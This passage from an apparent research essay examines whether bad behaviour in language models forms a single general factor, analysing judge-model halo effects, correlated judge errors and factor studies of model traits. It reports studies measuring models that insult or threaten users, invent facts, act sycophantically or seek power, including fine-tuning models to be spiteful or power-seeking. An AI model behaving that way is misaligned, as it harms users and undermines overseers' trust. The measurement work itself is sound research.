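Human informants, such as a man's wife and his colleague, have seen him on different days, but two judge models usually read the same transcript. If a normally polite model happens to be rude in that transcript, both judges will record it, and their agreement will make the rudeness look like a trait. Giving each judge different conversations with the same model avoids this.

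Tests with known answers don't depend on anyone's impression, but their scoring rules can themselves create clusters, for example when refusals count as good behaviour in some tests but not in others. Measurements of activations are less independent than they seem, because researchers usually find a misalignment direction by comparing answers that a judge has already sorted into good and bad. The judge's halo effect may therefore influence the direction too.

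### Four behaviours and two judges

Suppose a judge rates many models on four behaviours. Insulting users and threatening them both reflect hostility, while inventing facts and ignoring instructions both reflect carelessness, which is unrelated to hostility. Each rating loads .5 on its own pair's factor and .5 on the judge's halo, and the remaining half of its variance is chance.

The judge's ratings of insults and threats share both hostility and halo, so they correlate at .5 × .5 + .5 × .5 = .50. The ratings of insults and invented facts share only halo, so they correlate at .25.

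Four behaviours have four units of variance in total, and the first component accounts for 1 + .50 + .25 + .25 = 2 of them. The second, which contrasts hostility with carelessness, accounts for 1 + .50 - .25 - .25 = 1. With a few dozen models, random data often produce a second component at least that large, so a researcher using the usual cutoff would discard it and report a general factor of bad behaviour that doesn't exist.

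Now suppose a second judge rates the same models, with a halo unrelated to the first judge's. One judge's ratings of insults correlate .25 with the other's ratings of threats, because the two share only hostility, and 0 with the other's ratings of invented facts, because those share nothing.

Suppose instead that the judges have no halo, and every behaviour loads .5 on a real general tendency to behave badly. A single judge's ratings would have exactly the same correlations as before, but ratings from two judges would now have them too.

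| | One judge | Two judges, unrelated halos | Two judges, real general tendency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviours in the same pair | .50 | .25 | .50 |
| Behaviours in different pairs | .25 | 0 | .25 |

One judge therefore can't distinguish halo from a real general factor, but two judges can if their halos are unrelated.

Averaging the two judges' ratings before the analysis would lose this advantage, because it halves the variance due to chance as well as the variance due to halo. The averaged ratings would correlate .60 within a pair and .20 between pairs, and the first component would still explain half the variance. The researcher has to keep the judges separate and correlate one judge's rating of a behaviour with the other judge's rating of a different behaviour.

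The study also needs many models. With 24, the typical chance error in a correlation near zero is about .2, so a true correlation of 0 could easily come out as .25. With 200, the error is about .07.

### Halo in judge models

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score 977 Portuguese exam essays on five skills. After a statistical model removed the effects of essay quality and judge harshness, a judge's scores for different skills still correlated .26 on average, ranging from .15 to .49 by judge, which is a halo effect or something very similar.

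Trained human raters also show halo. On two sets of English essays scored by both people and models, no model showed more halo than the human rater who showed the most. Sunkavalli considers the comparison unresolved because the estimates depend heavily on the calibration. Halo estimates for the same human raters ranged from .00 to .26 in one analysis and from .36 to .59 in another.

Asking about each quality separately is a partial remedy. When Sunkavalli scored each skill in a separate request, the median halo of six cheaper models fell from .31 to .16. To reduce halo, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also used separate judgments as its main method. Some halo probably remains because each request still includes the whole essay.

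### Do different judges share a halo?

Two judges help only if their halos are unrelated, and judge models often make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two answers was better. The errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 correlated .56, although the three models come from different companies and were right more than 90% of the time. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

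More judges of the same kind don't help much. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, but if their errors had been independent, this would be expected on fewer than one. Their errors correlated .39 on average. By a standard formula, the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, or 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × .39). Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise that number above 1 ÷ .39, or about 2.6.

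Mixing different kinds of judges works better. In Hossain's study, the errors of leading commercial models correlated only .07 with those of small open models. In the four-behaviour example, two judges whose halos correlated .07 would give correlations of .27 within a pair and .02 between pairs, close to the true values. If their halos correlated .56, they would give .39 and .14, and a false general factor would partly return.

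Shared errors don't establish a shared halo, though, because two judges can misread the same difficult question without both having a favourable view of the model that answered it. The most direct evidence for a shared outlook comes from Contreras's study, where models' self-described Responsiveness correlated more strongly with judge models' ratings than with people's. If a single factor produced all three sets of scores, the correlation between self-descriptions and human ratings would be at least the product of the other two correlations, or about .31, but it was only .18. Judge models and the models they rate may therefore share a view of good behaviour that people don't share. The shortfall could be chance, since its confidence interval included zero.

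Hunter and colleagues had a second judge model rescore 1,200 answers, and the two judges' scores correlated .69 to .95, depending on the trait. At least on the traits with the highest agreement, this leaves little room for a halo peculiar to one judge, but two judges with the same halo would also agree. The best safeguard against a shared halo is a sample of human ratings, because people are less likely to share the judge models' biases.

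Researchers also have to decide which judges rate which models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges can considerably overestimate the accuracy of models from their own company, partly because a judge accepts wrong answers it would have given itself. Contreras therefore did not let judges rate models from their own company. But different models then get different panels, and Sunkavalli's judges differed in average harshness by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. A harsh panel lowers a model's scores on every behaviour, which has the same effect as halo unless the researcher corrects for it.

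### Choosing the behaviours

Two behaviours per cluster are enough to illustrate the argument but too few for a real study. Across the two judges, hostility has only one correlation, which can't determine two loadings. Plasticity has the same problem. Three behaviours per cluster would determine the loadings, and a fourth would make it possible to test them.

Some tests may also mix two tendencies, as some questionnaire items mix two traits. A model might ignore instructions out of either carelessness or contempt for the user. If that behaviour loaded .35 on each factor, one judge's rating of it would correlate about .18 (.35 × .5) with another judge's rating of insults. Adding more judges would not change this.

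Replacing mixed questions, as Hunter and colleagues did, removes accidental overlap but may also remove real overlap. DeYoung made the same complaint about Big Five questionnaires. It would be safer to analyse the behaviours both with and without these questions.

Zhao and colleagues used a stricter rule to decide whether a behaviour is a trait. They kept a feature only if a model showed it consistently within a task, models ranked similarly on it across tasks, and it distinguished between models. Only 79 of 318 features passed. Without such a rule, a study of misbehaviour could find factors that reflect its test questions rather than the models.

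### Factor analyses of models so far

| Study | Persons | Source of the scores | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pressure Reveals Character* | 24 models | One judge model | 1 |
| Contreras | 25 models | Models' answers about themselves | 5 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 80 models | Actions and word use during tasks | 6 |
| Hunter and colleagues | 73 to 89 versions of each of three models | One judge model | 3 |

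None of these studies seems to have based its factors on correlations between different informants' scores for different behaviours, so none can separate a general factor from halo.

This objection applies most strongly to the single factor in *Pressure Reveals Character*. The judge's scores correlated well with people's (.84 on 50 test conversations), but the judge and the people often gave different reasons. Their choices of which good behaviours a model had shown overlapped at .69, where 1 is complete overlap, and their choices of which bad behaviours it had shown overlapped at only .11. Vague criteria could explain this, but so could judges who form an overall impression first and look for reasons afterwards.

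Hunter's three factors are harder to attribute to a single overall impression. One combined narcissism, claims of superintelligence, love of risk, power-seeking and sycophancy. Another contrasted agreeableness and care for the user with punitiveness, and the last combined honesty, cooperation and rule-based ethics. The factors were nearly the same in all three models, with congruence coefficients of at least .92. But Hunter and colleagues used varimax rotation, which makes factors uncorrelated, so the result can't show whether there is a general factor above them. The traits also included no direct measure of curiosity or sociability, so a factor like Plasticity was unlikely to appear.

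In an earlier version of the experiment with six clusters of behaviour, only the empathy cluster reappeared in the activations of a Qwen model. All 24 fine-tunes moved the model's activations partly in the same direction, and this shared component made up about half the size of each change. Internal measurements could therefore suggest a single dimension that reflects fine-tuning more than good or bad behaviour.

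Zhao's six factors mostly describe working style, such as how often a model states a plan or how conversationally it writes. The team analysed actions and wording separately, so no factor could combine the two. The number of factors also depends on the analyst's judgment. Comparison with random data suggested 19 factors in Contreras's questionnaire, but he considered many of them minor effects of the method and chose five.

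### Which results would settle it?

The strongest evidence for one dimension would be positive correlations between all the bad behaviours when different informants, including people, rate them. A large first component from one judge would not be enough. The correlations should also pass the product test that a lone general factor failed in the Big Five data, and the pattern should hold among models of similar capability and among fine-tunes on varied data.

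Correlations between informants that are clearly higher within clusters than between them would support two dimensions. The researcher should name the clusters in advance, for example hostility and loss of restraint, and check that they reappear with new judges and new models. If the correlations between clusters were smaller but still positive, the two dimensions would be related. It would still be an open question whether a general factor explained that relation, as it is for Stability and Plasticity.

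If there are many dimensions, informants should agree about each behaviour, but one informant's rating of a behaviour should only weakly predict another informant's rating of a different behaviour. Without that agreement, the low correlations could come from unreliable ratings. New factors that kept appearing as researchers added behaviours would also be evidence of many dimensions.

Researchers can also change one trait in a model and see what happens to the others, which psychologists can't do with people. If two behaviours depend on one shared factor, and training works by changing that factor, then training either behaviour should raise the other. Hunter and colleagues found that this prediction often fails. Training models to be spiteful raised their power-seeking by .43 standardised units, but training them to seek power raised spitefulness by only .12. Across all pairs of traits, the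 effect in one direction predicted the effect in the other poorly for fine-tuning (rank correlation .18) and better for training with rewards (.56). They ran each fine-tune only once, so some of the asymmetry is probably chance. The rest suggests that some traits affect others directly. A factor analysis would miss this because a correlation is the same in both directions.
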